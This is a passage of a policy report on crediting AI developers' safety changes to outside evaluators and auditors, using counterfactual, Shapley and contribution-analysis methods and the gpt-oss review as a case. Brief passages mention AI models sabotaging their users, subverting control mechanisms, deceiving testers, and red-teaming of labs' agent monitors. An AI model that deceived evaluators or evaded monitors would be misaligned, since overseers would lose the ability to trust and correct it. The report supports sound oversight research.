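# Crediting changes in AI developers' safety practice to auditors, evaluators and other intermediaries

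## Who the intermediaries are and what counts as a change in practice

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. These developers also decide how to test a model for danger, what safeguards to put around it and when to release it. Outsiders see little of that work, and over the past few years a small field of organisations has grown up to examine it on their behalf. These organisations test models before release, attack safeguards to find weaknesses, read internal risk assessments and publish grades. An intermediary here is an organisation that examines developers, either for others or at the developer's own request, but neither builds the model nor makes the law. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, puts the number of organisations in the field at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This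 is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Intermediaries often say, or hear from developers, that their work made AI safer. Testing such a claim first requires establishing who these organisations are and what would count as a developer changing its practice because of them.

### The kinds of intermediary

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" loosely. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes an analysis of hundreds of assessment efforts, in which the words were sometimes synonyms and sometimes meant dramatically different activities. In this report, an evaluator tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, typically by giving it a series of questions or staged situations and analysing its responses. An auditor checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public does not see. A red-team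 vendor is a firm paid to attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

These terms describe jobs, and one organisation may do several. The 2026 entries in *Updates*, a dated list of publications by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), include a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and three-week red-teaming exercises against the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The reviews come close to auditing. Donations fund METR, though it discloses that developers give it access and free use of their models.

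Other specialists have narrower interests. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, also a nonprofit, describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo also offers a product, so the line between research group and business is not sharp.

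Some testers are commercial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions Irregular, which evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Gray Swan, which tests whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The consultancy Accenture entered the market in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty.

Governments also run testing bodies. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models by agreement with the developer. They count as intermediaries rather than regulators because they cannot demand access, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members work on shared evaluation methods.

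Other bodies grade companies mainly from public documents and don't need anyone's permission. SaferAI, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch grade developers' safety policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose; Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, draws partly on Anthropic's public statements about how it gathers training data.

Auditors in the strict sense barely exist yet. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside checks on developers' claims and practices that draw on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and in January 2026 they judged that nobody was doing this in full. The closest example they found was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model works to undermine the people relying on it. They counted that review among the first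 audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. One reason full audits are lacking is that developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. So when a politician or a company promises "auditors", the work that follows may well be evaluation.

### What they see and what they produce

What an intermediary can change depends a good deal on what it can see. Brundage and colleagues sort access by depth:

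- With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as any customer can.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the workings, such as the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer.
- White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety refusals.

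At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only public, black-box access to models. A few got access before launch, but rarely more than a few weeks early.

When reviewers assess a company's reasoning, documents and conversations matter more than model access. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a later Anthropic report, draws on five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. Unlike documents, employees can point out gaps in a reviewer's knowledge. "They tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers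 worry it won't be enough* (2026). Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have had agreements to work inside the companies, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe.

Time is the other limit. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release, reduced the scope of the assessment, and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A test that finishes days before launch can still lead to a caveat or a quick fix, but it leaves the developer very little time to rebuild a safeguard.

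The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm a developer's findings by rerunning its tests or checking whether the evidence supports its conclusion. Some test robustness by trying different methods, including attacks on safeguards. Others supplement the developer's staff with expertise or extra labor. What the assessor produces depends on the purpose. A confirming reviewer tends to write recommendations about method, while one who attacks safeguards provides a list of weaknesses. A supplementary team may design a test that the developer then runs as its own, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whose work it was.

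The public learns about much of this work only through the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Cards vary in how well they report outside work. Brundage and colleagues found that many mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind frequently refers to outside assessment without naming the assessors. Some evaluators help by publishing full reports on their own sites.

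The other relevant document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum describes a typical design in which the developer's staff first test whether a model crosses a threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer must apply safeguards, measure how well they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before further training or release. Outside assessors can take part in either stage.

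### Output, outcome and impact

Suppose an evaluator finds a way of phrasing questions that gets a model to give dangerous advice about pathogens. The evaluator's output is the report it sends to the developer. The outcome is that the developer retrains the filter that should have caught the questions. The impact, if there is one, is that someone who would have used the advice to hurt people can't get it.

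A change in a developer's practice is an outcome, the step between an intermediary's outputs, such as reports, and its impact on harm. Outputs are easy to count but prove little, since a developer can read a report and carry on. Bogen recalls a number of cases in which an audit or evaluation identified a problem and the response amounted to "that's interesting, but we're going to move forward". Impact would be the best measure, but no one can measure it. The gravest harms at issue are rare or have never happened, and researchers told NPR that tests often cannot predict how a model will behave in the real world. Outcomes, by contrast, sometimes leave evidence.

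A developer may patch a vulnerability without making anyone safer if the next one is just as easy to find. It may also strengthen its safeguards because it expects an examination, a possibility Brundage and colleagues raise. In that case, the outcome comes before any output, such as a report.

A developer's decision to hire an evaluator should not count towards the evaluator's record. Giving outsiders access can be a real change in the developer's practice, but intermediaries need that access before they can have any influence, so it is poor evidence of their influence.

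### A ladder of changes

A change in practice is an observable difference in what a developer does about safety. It can range from a corrected sentence to a new industry-wide practice.

| Change | What the developer does | Where an outsider could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording edit | Corrects or qualifies a claim in a system card or risk report | Differences between published versions; for an edit to a draft, only the reviewer's or developer's account |
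| Rerun or added test | Repeats an evaluation with better settings, or tests for something it had left out | Methods and results in the system card, if it gives enough detail |
| Patch | Closes one particular hole | A repeat of the attack, if the system is public; otherwise a statement by the tester or developer |
| Redesigned safeguard | Rebuilds a protection so that a whole class of attacks fails | Technical descriptions, and the results of outside attacks on successive releases |
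| Delayed or altered release | Holds a model back, limits who may use it, or drops a feature | Launch date and terms of access; the original plan is seldom public |
| New company policy | Commits itself to a test, threshold or procedure for future models | Successive versions of the safety framework |
| Shared norm | Adopts a practice that other developers also adopt | Several companies' frameworks and system cards, over years |

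These changes are ordered from narrow to broad, but a broader change is not necessarily more valuable. For example, a patch that stops a model from giving real help with a weapon is more valuable than a policy nobody follows.

Changes higher up the scale are also not consistently easier for outsiders to see. METR's list of publications includes its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights are public, and OpenAI's follow-up, so a reader can look for tests that changed. METR's attacks on the two companies' internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, but outsiders cannot repeat the attacks and have to rely on what METR and the companies report about any repairs. Delays may be the hardest to see. NPR mentions postponing a release as one thing a developer might do after finding bad behaviour, but if the company never announced a date, outsiders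 cannot tell that the release was postponed.

Policies and norms are much easier to see than patches. METR states on its *Careers* page that it helped propose frontier safety policies and that most major developers have now adopted them. Anyone can check the adoption because the documents are public, but they don't show how much METR had to do with it. Many people were pressing for such policies, and the developers had their own reasons to write them. A patch may be invisible to the public, but when it closes exactly the hole that a tester reported the week before, there are few possible causes.

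### Why the question matters in late 2026

Outside evaluators have become central to AI developers' safety promises. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge with four layers of control. One layer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether a company's safety controls are working. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but with no deadline for the auditor to finish. Funding for outside evaluation is also substantial. The evaluator METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August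 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. In the EU, draft rules spell out access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever a developer's own employees can reach, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed.

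All of these people are counting on examination to change what developers do. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Brundage and colleagues can point to safety issues that AISI and CAISI found and developers addressed before release, which are hard to reconcile with such a blanket dismissal. But a few good cases cannot show how often a finding leads to no change, or how many of the fixes developers would have made on their own.

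## What it means to credit a change to an intermediary

When we say that an evaluator made a developer fix something, we compare what happened with the counterfactual, the unobserved course of events in which the evaluator was not involved. In *Shapley values*, an essay on sharing credit among charities and other groups, Sempere (2019) gives the usual measure of an agent's impact as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without it.

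Suppose a new model has a flaw that the developer's own staff would fix before release with probability 0.6. If an outside evaluator also examines the model, the probability rises to 0.9. The evaluator's counterfactual credit is the difference, 0.3 of a fix. Out of 100 such flaws, the developer would on average fix 60 anyway and another 30 only because of the evaluator, and 10 would reach the public.

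Those numbers could arise if the internal team finds 60 of the 100 flaws and the evaluator finds 75, with the evaluator just as likely to catch a flaw the team missed as one it caught. The two then have 45 findings in common, the evaluator alone finds 30, the team alone finds 15, and nobody finds the last 10. If the developer fixes every flaw it hears about, the evaluator can truthfully list 75 findings that the developer fixed. Only 30 of those fixes depended on the evaluator, so the list makes the evaluator's effect look two and a half times as large as it was.

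The 0.6, the share of flaws the internal team would have fixed without the evaluator, is hard to estimate because nobody can rerun the release without the evaluator. The credit depends heavily on this guess. If the internal team would really have fixed 80 of the 100 flaws, and the total with the evaluator is still 90, the credit drops from 30 fixes to 10.

"Without the evaluator" can also mean either without that particular organisation or without any outside evaluation. Sempere mentions the Iodine Global Network, a charity whose counterfactual value would be zero if another organisation would have taken its place. An evaluator could be in the same position if the developer would have hired a competitor. A foundation choosing whether to fund one evaluator needs to imagine the world without that organisation, while a legislator deciding whether to require outside evaluation needs to imagine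 a world without any. The credit could be much larger in the legislator's comparison.

### Two ways for the subtraction to go wrong

For the 45 flaws that both the internal team and the evaluator found, either finding was enough to bring about the fix. If either party had been absent, the developer would still have fixed the flaw, so a counterfactual test gives neither any credit even though the fix took place. This is called overdetermination. Sempere's example is the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented, so neither made a counterfactual difference.

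*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) discusses a similar case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the outcome worse, given what the other does. Parfit keeps the subtraction test for single acts but adds a second test for groups, under which people can together cause something that none of them affects alone. The responsible group is the smallest one that would have prevented the outcome if all its members had acted differently. Choosing the smallest group excludes bystanders. By this test, the evaluator and the internal team together produced the 45 fixes, even though subtraction gives neither any credit individually.

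The test doesn't always pick out one group. Parfit imagines five people standing on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners when four would be heavy enough. The same problem arises when management receives three reports of the same flaw, any two of which would have persuaded it to hold back a release. Each of the three possible pairs of reports is a smallest group, and there is no reason to prefer one pair over the others.

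The subtraction can also assign too much credit. Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw shortly before launch, and a manager inside the company insists on postponing the launch to repair it. If either had not acted, the company would have launched without the repair, so the subtraction credits each with the whole repair and counts it twice. Sempere describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units, which adds up to 30.

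Parfit sees no mistake here. If four rescuers are all needed to save a hundred people, he accepts that each can count as having saved a hundred, with the others' help. That seems right for each claim taken alone, but the claims can't be added together. If an evaluator, a campaign group and a government institute each tell their backers that they brought about the same delayed release, all three may be correct, but a foundation that funds all three and adds up their reports will count three delays instead of one.

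### Dividing one change among several parties

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed a rule in the early 1950s for dividing a joint gain so that the parts always sum to the whole. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time, and give each party whatever its arrival adds. Because the answer depends on the order, repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

Share of a party = the average, over all orders, of V(those already there plus the party) − V(those already there)

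Here V is the value that a set of parties would produce by themselves. If a change needs both outside pressure (press coverage, for example) and a finding by either the evaluator or the internal team, V is 1 for any set that contains pressure and at least one of those two, and 0 for every other set. The three parties (pressure, the evaluator and the internal team) can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival completes the change |
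|---|---|
| Pressure, evaluator, internal team | Evaluator |
| Pressure, internal team, evaluator | Internal team |
| Evaluator, pressure, internal team | Pressure |
| Evaluator, internal team, pressure | Pressure |
| Internal team, pressure, evaluator | Pressure |
| Internal team, evaluator, pressure | Pressure |

Pressure completes the change in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The evaluator and the internal team each get 1/6. Simple subtraction would have given pressure 1 and the evaluator and the internal team 0 each. The orders are hypothetical and don't depend on who found the flaw first.

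Sempere reaches the same split for a job opening with two interchangeable applicants, where the organisation that created the post gets two-thirds of the impact. With three applicants, the organisation gets three-quarters and each applicant gets one-twelfth. Likewise, each additional evaluator who could have made the finding would shrink the other evaluators' shares.

The rule is attractive because four modest requirements determine it completely. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable parties must get equal shares, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, and when one project is the sum of two others, a party's share must be the sum of its shares in them. Sempere also likes that a party cannot collect more by waiting until everyone else has committed and then claiming that its contribution was decisive.

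### Why a share is a poor guide to funding

The evaluator and the internal team each get a Shapley share of 1/2 whether either alone would have been enough to produce the fix or both were necessary. The difference matters a great deal to a foundation funding the evaluator, because ending that funding would lose the fix only if both were necessary.

The example of the 100 flaws shows the same thing less starkly. The evaluator found 75 and the internal team 60, and their Shapley shares are 52.5 and 37.5 fixes, which sum to the 90 the developer made. But the foundation's grant bought only 30 extra fixes, so treating the evaluator's share as the return on the grant would overstate that return by three-quarters.

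What other people have already decided matters too. Alice and Bob could pool their money to produce 15 units of good, or each spend $1,000 on a separate project worth 10. If each maximises counterfactual credit, each compares 15 with 10 and chooses the joint project, so they produce 15 units instead of 20. If each maximises a Shapley share, each compares 7.5 with 10 and they produce the 20. Sempere takes this as an argument for shares, and it's a good one while both decisions are open. But suppose Alice has already paid into the joint project and can't get her money back. Bob's choice is now between a total of 15 units and a total of 10. If he still compares 7.5 with 10, he picks the separate project and 5 units are lost. A defender of shares can reply that Alice's payment is now a fixed fact, so Bob should leave her out of the calculation. That fixes the problem, but once she is left out,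 Bob's Shapley share is the same as his counterfactual credit.

A foundation deciding whether to renew an evaluator's grant is often in Bob's position, because the developer already employs a safety team and other evaluators already have contracts. In a related example of redundancy from Parfit, a fifth rescuer joins four who could have saved a hundred miners without help. Dividing the total equally credits each rescuer with twenty lives, which looks better than going elsewhere to save ten people alone, so the fifth rescuer stays and those ten people die. Shapley shares can avoid this particular error if the calculation includes what the fifth rescuer could have done elsewhere, but an evaluator's report on its own achievements is unlikely to include that. A fifth team testing whether the same flagship model can help with biological weapons may get a respectable share of the credit for whatever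 the developer fixes, while another developer's model goes untested.

Shares also depend on what counts as a single party. Sempere gives the example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state. The charity's share is 250,000 people vaccinated if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. In the worked case above, if "pressure" consisted of a newspaper and a regulator and the change needed both, each finder's share would drop from 1/6 to 1/12, even though nobody had acted differently.

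The calculation also needs a value for every possible combination of parties. Three parties make eight combinations, counting the empty one, and ten make 1,024. A computer can easily handle that many, but someone has to supply the values, including the one for a developer with outside evaluators and no safety staff of its own. Simple subtraction requires estimating only one situation that didn't happen, and even that is hard.

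Duplicated findings are not a waste, because nobody knows before the tests begin which flaws the internal team will miss. The same work produced the 45 redundant findings and the other 30. For a funding decision, the useful figure is the credit expected before testing, across all the flaws an evaluator might find.

### Credit for speed

An evaluator may only bring forward a fix that the developer would have made a few weeks later. If credit depends only on whether the fix would eventually have happened anyway, the evaluator gets no credit, which seems too harsh.

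The obvious solution is to measure how much sooner the intermediary made the change happen. Suppose an evaluator reports a flaw two weeks before a model's release and the developer fixes it at once. Without the report, the internal team would have found and fixed the flaw six weeks later, four weeks after release. The evaluator gets credit for preventing four weeks in which users could have exploited the flaw. The value of that depends on how many people would have found the flaw and what they would have done with it. If the release had been eight weeks away, the same six-week head start would not have protected the public, though it might have made the developer's schedule easier.

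Intermediaries probably often deserve credit for making company policies and shared norms arrive sooner. For example, an organisation that pressed early for safety frameworks may have brought them forward by a year or two without being the reason they exist. That can still matter a lot if dangerous abilities appear during those years. But supporting such a claim requires knowing both when the developer acted and when it would have acted unprompted, and the second date is rarely documented.

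An intermediary can also earn credit for causing a delay. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists "buying time" among the ways auditing could help, because an audit might delay the release of one system or the training of the next, giving safety researchers more time to work. The credit depends on what researchers do with the extra time and on whether a competitor releases something equally dangerous in the meantime.

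### Changes that leave no finding

A developer that expects an examination may run extra tests beforehand, fix what they reveal and give the evaluator a better model. This is the anticipation effect. Apollo Research describes it as a way of instilling safety norms, since a company that would face consequences for failing an audit has a reason to be careful early on. Apollo claims only that the mere existence of auditors may already raise safety "slightly".

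An evaluator can therefore have a larger effect but leave less evidence of it. In the earlier example of 100 flaws, the internal team would have found 60 without an evaluator. The evaluator still catches 75% of the flaws present, whether or not the team has also caught them, but how hard the team works changes once it knows that an examination is coming.

| How the internal team responds | Flaws the team finds | Flaws only the evaluator finds | Total fixed | Gain over the original 60 |
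|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Prepares for the examination | 80 | 15 | 95 | 35 |
| Leaves the work to the evaluator | 40 | 45 | 85 | 25 |

When the team prepares for the evaluation, the evaluator's unique findings fall by half, but the true gain rises. Of the 35 fixes that make up that gain, 20 happen before the evaluator has looked at anything. When the team slackens, the evaluator's list of findings is at its most impressive even though its effect is smallest. Apollo Research also worries that developers may feel free to neglect their own safety work because they count on auditors to catch problems.

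The numbers are invented, but they show why a count of findings can point in the wrong direction. They also show that "without the evaluator" can mean two things. If the developer had expected an examination but never received the report, it would have missed the 15 unique findings. If it had never expected an examination, it would have missed those findings and not made the 20 early fixes either.

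A useless evaluator would also report no findings. If an organisation attributes every clean result to its own deterrent effect, no result could contradict its claim. The claim becomes testable if the developer changed its behaviour after learning of the examination and before it began, and more so if similar companies with no examination ahead of them didn't change. Even then, the credit may belong to the prospect of being examined by anyone, rather than to the particular evaluator.

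### Contribution analysis

People who evaluate public programmes ran into these problems decades ago. A job-training scheme or a health campaign works alongside many other influences, and often there is no comparison group. In response, John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked with the federal auditor-general, first sketched contribution analysis in 1999. Evaluators who use it judge whether it is reasonable to conclude that an intervention was one of the causes of a change, instead of trying to work out how much of the change it caused.

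BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a practitioners' guide, describes Mayne's six steps. They would apply as follows to the earlier example, in which a developer retrained its filter after an evaluator's report on pathogen advice.

1. Set out the question. Did the evaluator's report contribute to the retraining? The analyst also decides how much confidence the answer needs, and whether a contribution is plausible at all given the scale of the work. If a four-day test supposedly transformed a company's whole approach to safety, it may not be worth going on.
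2. Write down the theory of change, meaning the steps by which the report should have led to the retraining, and what each step assumes. The report has to reach the people who run the filter, they have to be able to reproduce the problem, and somebody with authority has to give them time before launch. The analyst also lists other influences, such as the company's own tests or a recent scandal.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists on each step, each assumption and each of the other influences.
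4. Assemble the "contribution story" and look for its weak points. Which steps rest on little evidence? Who disputes the story, and why?
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weakest, through interviews, for instance.
6. Revise the story, and return to an earlier step if it still has holes.

TASO's *Contribution Analysis*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, explains that in step 2 of the method, Mayne distinguished between what a programme controls, what it influences directly and what it influences only indirectly. For an evaluator, these are roughly its outputs, outcomes and impact. A contribution claim is weaker for outcomes than for outputs, and weakest for impact.

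According to TASO, the analyst may infer a contribution when the theory of change is plausible, the activities took place, evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred, and the analyst has accounted for other influences.

A well-resourced study can put a lot of work into deciding whether an intermediary deserves credit for a change. BetterEvaluation describes an evaluation of whether two forestry research centres had influenced forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. The centres, like most AI evaluators, had no power to give orders. The study team traced five possible pathways of influence, using 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies. They concluded that the centres had mattered most through national management standards and through the criteria certifiers use to judge timber companies.

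#### Why Mayne gives no percentage

Mayne thought of an intervention as one part of a "causal package". Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, trace the idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes as INUS conditions. INUS stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In the earlier worked case, the evaluator's finding was insufficient because nothing would have changed without outside pressure. It was a necessary part of the package "pressure plus the evaluator's finding", which was sufficient for the change. The package was unnecessary because pressure plus the internal team's finding would also have produced the change.

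Each part of a package depends on the others. If the developer acts only when it has both a finding and outside pressure, there is no fact about whether the finding caused 40% of the change. An evaluator can divide the credit using a rule such as Shapley's, but the percentages then come from the rule. BetterEvaluation accordingly lists "to what extent, quantitatively" among the questions for which the method is unsuitable.

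Funders of studies still kept asking "how much". Nielsen and Lemire recount that Mayne accepted this as a practical reality, and that he and Giel Ton later explored "contribution scores" for ranking the importance of different causes. A ranking could be useful to a funder, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened otherwise.

An evaluator can contribute to a fix and still get no counterfactual credit, because the fix would have happened anyway. If the developer acted on the evaluator's report, the report contributed, even if an internal team was due to report the same problem the next morning. Showing that an evaluator contributed to a fix therefore doesn't show that users would have been worse off without the evaluator.

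#### How weak claims get through

Contribution analysis is often criticized for letting a plausible story pass for a tested one. Suppose an evaluator reports a flaw on 3 March, the developer retrains the filter on 20 March, and a manager publicly thanks the evaluator. Each step in the theory of change seems to have happened. But the internal team may have scheduled the retraining in February. An analyst who only looks for signs that the expected steps took place will miss the earlier schedule and accept the weak claim that the evaluator's report caused the retraining.

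The criteria Mayne set out in 2011, as listed by Nielsen and Lemire, offer some protection because they include disproving alternative explanations. By 2019, however, Mayne was arguing that external causes play only a limited role in arriving at contribution claims, and that a robust theory of change guards against bias. This is reasonable up to a point, since showing that press coverage also mattered doesn't refute the claim that the evaluator's report mattered. It is much less reasonable when the rival explanation is that the report did nothing and the developer was already working on the change. To rule that out, the analyst has to test whether the report influenced the decision, because showing that events happened in the expected order isn't enough.

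Mayne and Barbara Befani conceded part of the problem in 2014. TASO quotes them as saying that contribution analysis doesn't explicitly discuss "the types and strength of evidence used". They suggested adding tests from process tracing, a method that checks rival explanations of a single case against the traces each would leave. Other evaluators have built tools for listing and weighing rival causes. These are optional, though. Nielsen and Lemire cite the evaluation scholar James McDavid's view that some published work is contribution analysis in name only, and they propose quality standards that would require analysts to test alternative explanations systematically.

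When evaluators apply the method properly, it can produce unwelcome answers. TASO describes a study of two European Commission programmes that paid organisations to hold citizens' debates about the EU. The evaluators ran 21 case studies, looking for evidence both for and against each intended contribution. Participants were mostly enthusiastic, but the debates never spread beyond a small audience and had no influence on public opinion. The programme managers strongly challenged the draft, and the evaluators had to find more evidence for some findings and reword others. An AI evaluator that writes its own contribution story has nobody to challenge it in this way unless it invites someone.

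### The chain that auditors need to establish

Contribution analysis requires a theory of change, and Apollo Research published one for AI auditing in 2023. Apollo wanted to do such audits itself, so the document is best read as a statement of what would have to happen for audits to help.

Apollo distinguishes five kinds of audit by the decision each is meant to affect. Evaluations of a finished system are meant to stop a developer from releasing something dangerous. Audits of training plans happen earlier and are meant to keep some dangerous systems from being built. Deployment audits inform decisions about who gets access to a system and what tools it has, such as an internet connection. Security audits are meant to make theft and misuse harder. Governance audits assess whether the institutions involved are set up to make responsible decisions. A claim that an intermediary influenced a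 developer should name the decision affected, because a test of a finished model is little evidence of whether anyone reconsidered how to train it.

The main route from an audit to a safer system has four steps. Most of the possible failures listed for these steps come from Apollo, and the last column adds the rival explanation an analyst would need to rule out.

| Link | How it can break | Rival explanation |
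|---|---|---|
| An auditor examines the system | Companies that choose their own auditors drive down cost and, with it, rigour | Developers that were already careful are the ones that invite auditors |
| The auditor finds a real problem | Tests of behaviour can reveal a danger but can't prove that there is none | The internal team already knew |
| The developer acts on the finding | Recommendations don't bind, and the auditor may not know how to solve the problem | The developer had already planned the change, or someone else forced it |
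| The change makes the system safer | Developers train models to pass the test | Some other safeguard removed the danger |

A chain is less certain than any of its links. If each of the four links independently has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain holds about 41% of the time, so it makes sense to focus on the links with the weakest evidence. For most AI audits, the first link is easy to establish because the auditor and developer both announce the work. The second can often be checked if the auditor publishes its methods.

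The third link is harder, and Apollo emphasizes it most. Apollo says audits have little point if their recommendations don't lead to action, and it wants regulators to be able to enforce the recommendations. Auditors had no power to enforce them in 2023, and the voluntary White House accord doesn't give them any.

The danger at the fourth link is a change that satisfies only the auditor. If a developer trains its next model on the auditor's test questions, the score improves but the underlying behaviour may not. Apollo also fears a subtler form of this, in which developers keep only the systems that pass every test and so select those best at deceiving testers. Its partial remedy is to withhold some tests from developers and use them rarely. For someone trying to credit an auditor with a real improvement, results on those withheld tests are much stronger evidence than a better score on the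 original ones.

Apollo also describes routes that don't depend on an auditor finding a problem and a developer fixing it. An auditor that works with several developers can carry good practice from one to another. A striking demonstration, such as one of a model with superhuman hacking skills, might persuade politicians to regulate, and the law might then change what every developer does. These routes could matter more than any number of individual fixes, but they also involve many more people. By the time a legislature has acted, the auditor's demonstration is one of many influences.

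## Records of recommendations and developers' responses

A developer may do nothing about a real problem that an auditor finds. The most direct way to check whether it acted is a recommendation log, which lists each request an intermediary made and the developer's response. A good log gives the wording and date of every recommendation, how urgent the reviewer thought it was, what the developer did, the developer's reasons if it declined, and where a reader can see the result.

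People usually boil a log down to an adoption rate:

Adoption rate = recommendations the developer adopted ÷ recommendations the reviewer made

Both numbers in the adoption rate depend on judgement. Someone has to decide whether half-finished work counts, whether the same request from two reviewers is one recommendation or two, and whether the developer or the reviewer does the counting. The formula also gives a clearer sentence in a report the same weight as a postponed release, so a reviewer who wants a high rate can get one by asking for easy things. And a developer may adopt something it was going to do anyway, in which case the reviewer gets no counterfactual credit.

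Still, a log is much better evidence than a general statement that a review "strengthened safety", because it lists particular changes that a reader can look for.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

The fullest public record of this kind in AI comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download these models and train them further, and OpenAI can't add safeguards or withdraw them afterwards, so it simulated an attack before the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how its researchers rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version on expert biology data and another on hacking exercises to see whether either would reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

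OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They read an early draft of the research paper and details of the training data, and questioned the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI had by then tried the method only on another model, o4-mini. According to METR, OpenAI later ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' recommendations.

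OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. By these figures, it acted on half of the recommendations overall, three-quarters of the highly urgent ones and 2 of the other 10. METR separately reports on its own 17 recommendations.

| Recommendations counted | Who counted | Adopted | Made | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
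| All reviewers, all | OpenAI | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| All reviewers, urgent | OpenAI | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| All reviewers, less urgent | OpenAI | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| METR, all | OpenAI | 9 | 17 | 53% |
| METR, all | METR | 8 | 17 | 47% |
| METR, urgent | METR | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| METR, less urgent | METR | 3 | 11 | 27% |

OpenAI did most of what the reviewers considered urgent and little of the rest, which is roughly what one would hope for from a team about to launch a model. The overall rate of 50% is less informative because it combines the two groups.

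OpenAI's totals and METR's are inconsistent, though. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other 5. But METR marked only 6 of its own as urgent, which leaves 6 of the 12 urgent recommendations to come from those 5. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests and called the result urgent if any reviewer had, or someone may have changed the labels. Whatever the reason, subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's is not a reliable way to find out how the other reviewers fared.

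In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI lists ten items it implemented. All ten fall in the lowest two levels of the scale that runs from wording edits to shared norms. Some are clarifications, such as stating how much computing power and expertise the imagined attacker has. Most are new or repeated tests and analyses. For instance, OpenAI updated an out-of-date virology test and separated the questions the model refused to answer from those it couldn't answer.

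The most consequential requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. METR focused on it because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. If ProtocolQA was giving misleading results, OpenAI could have placed a model on the wrong side of the threshold. METR therefore asked for additional checks on the test and for attack training that resembled it more closely.

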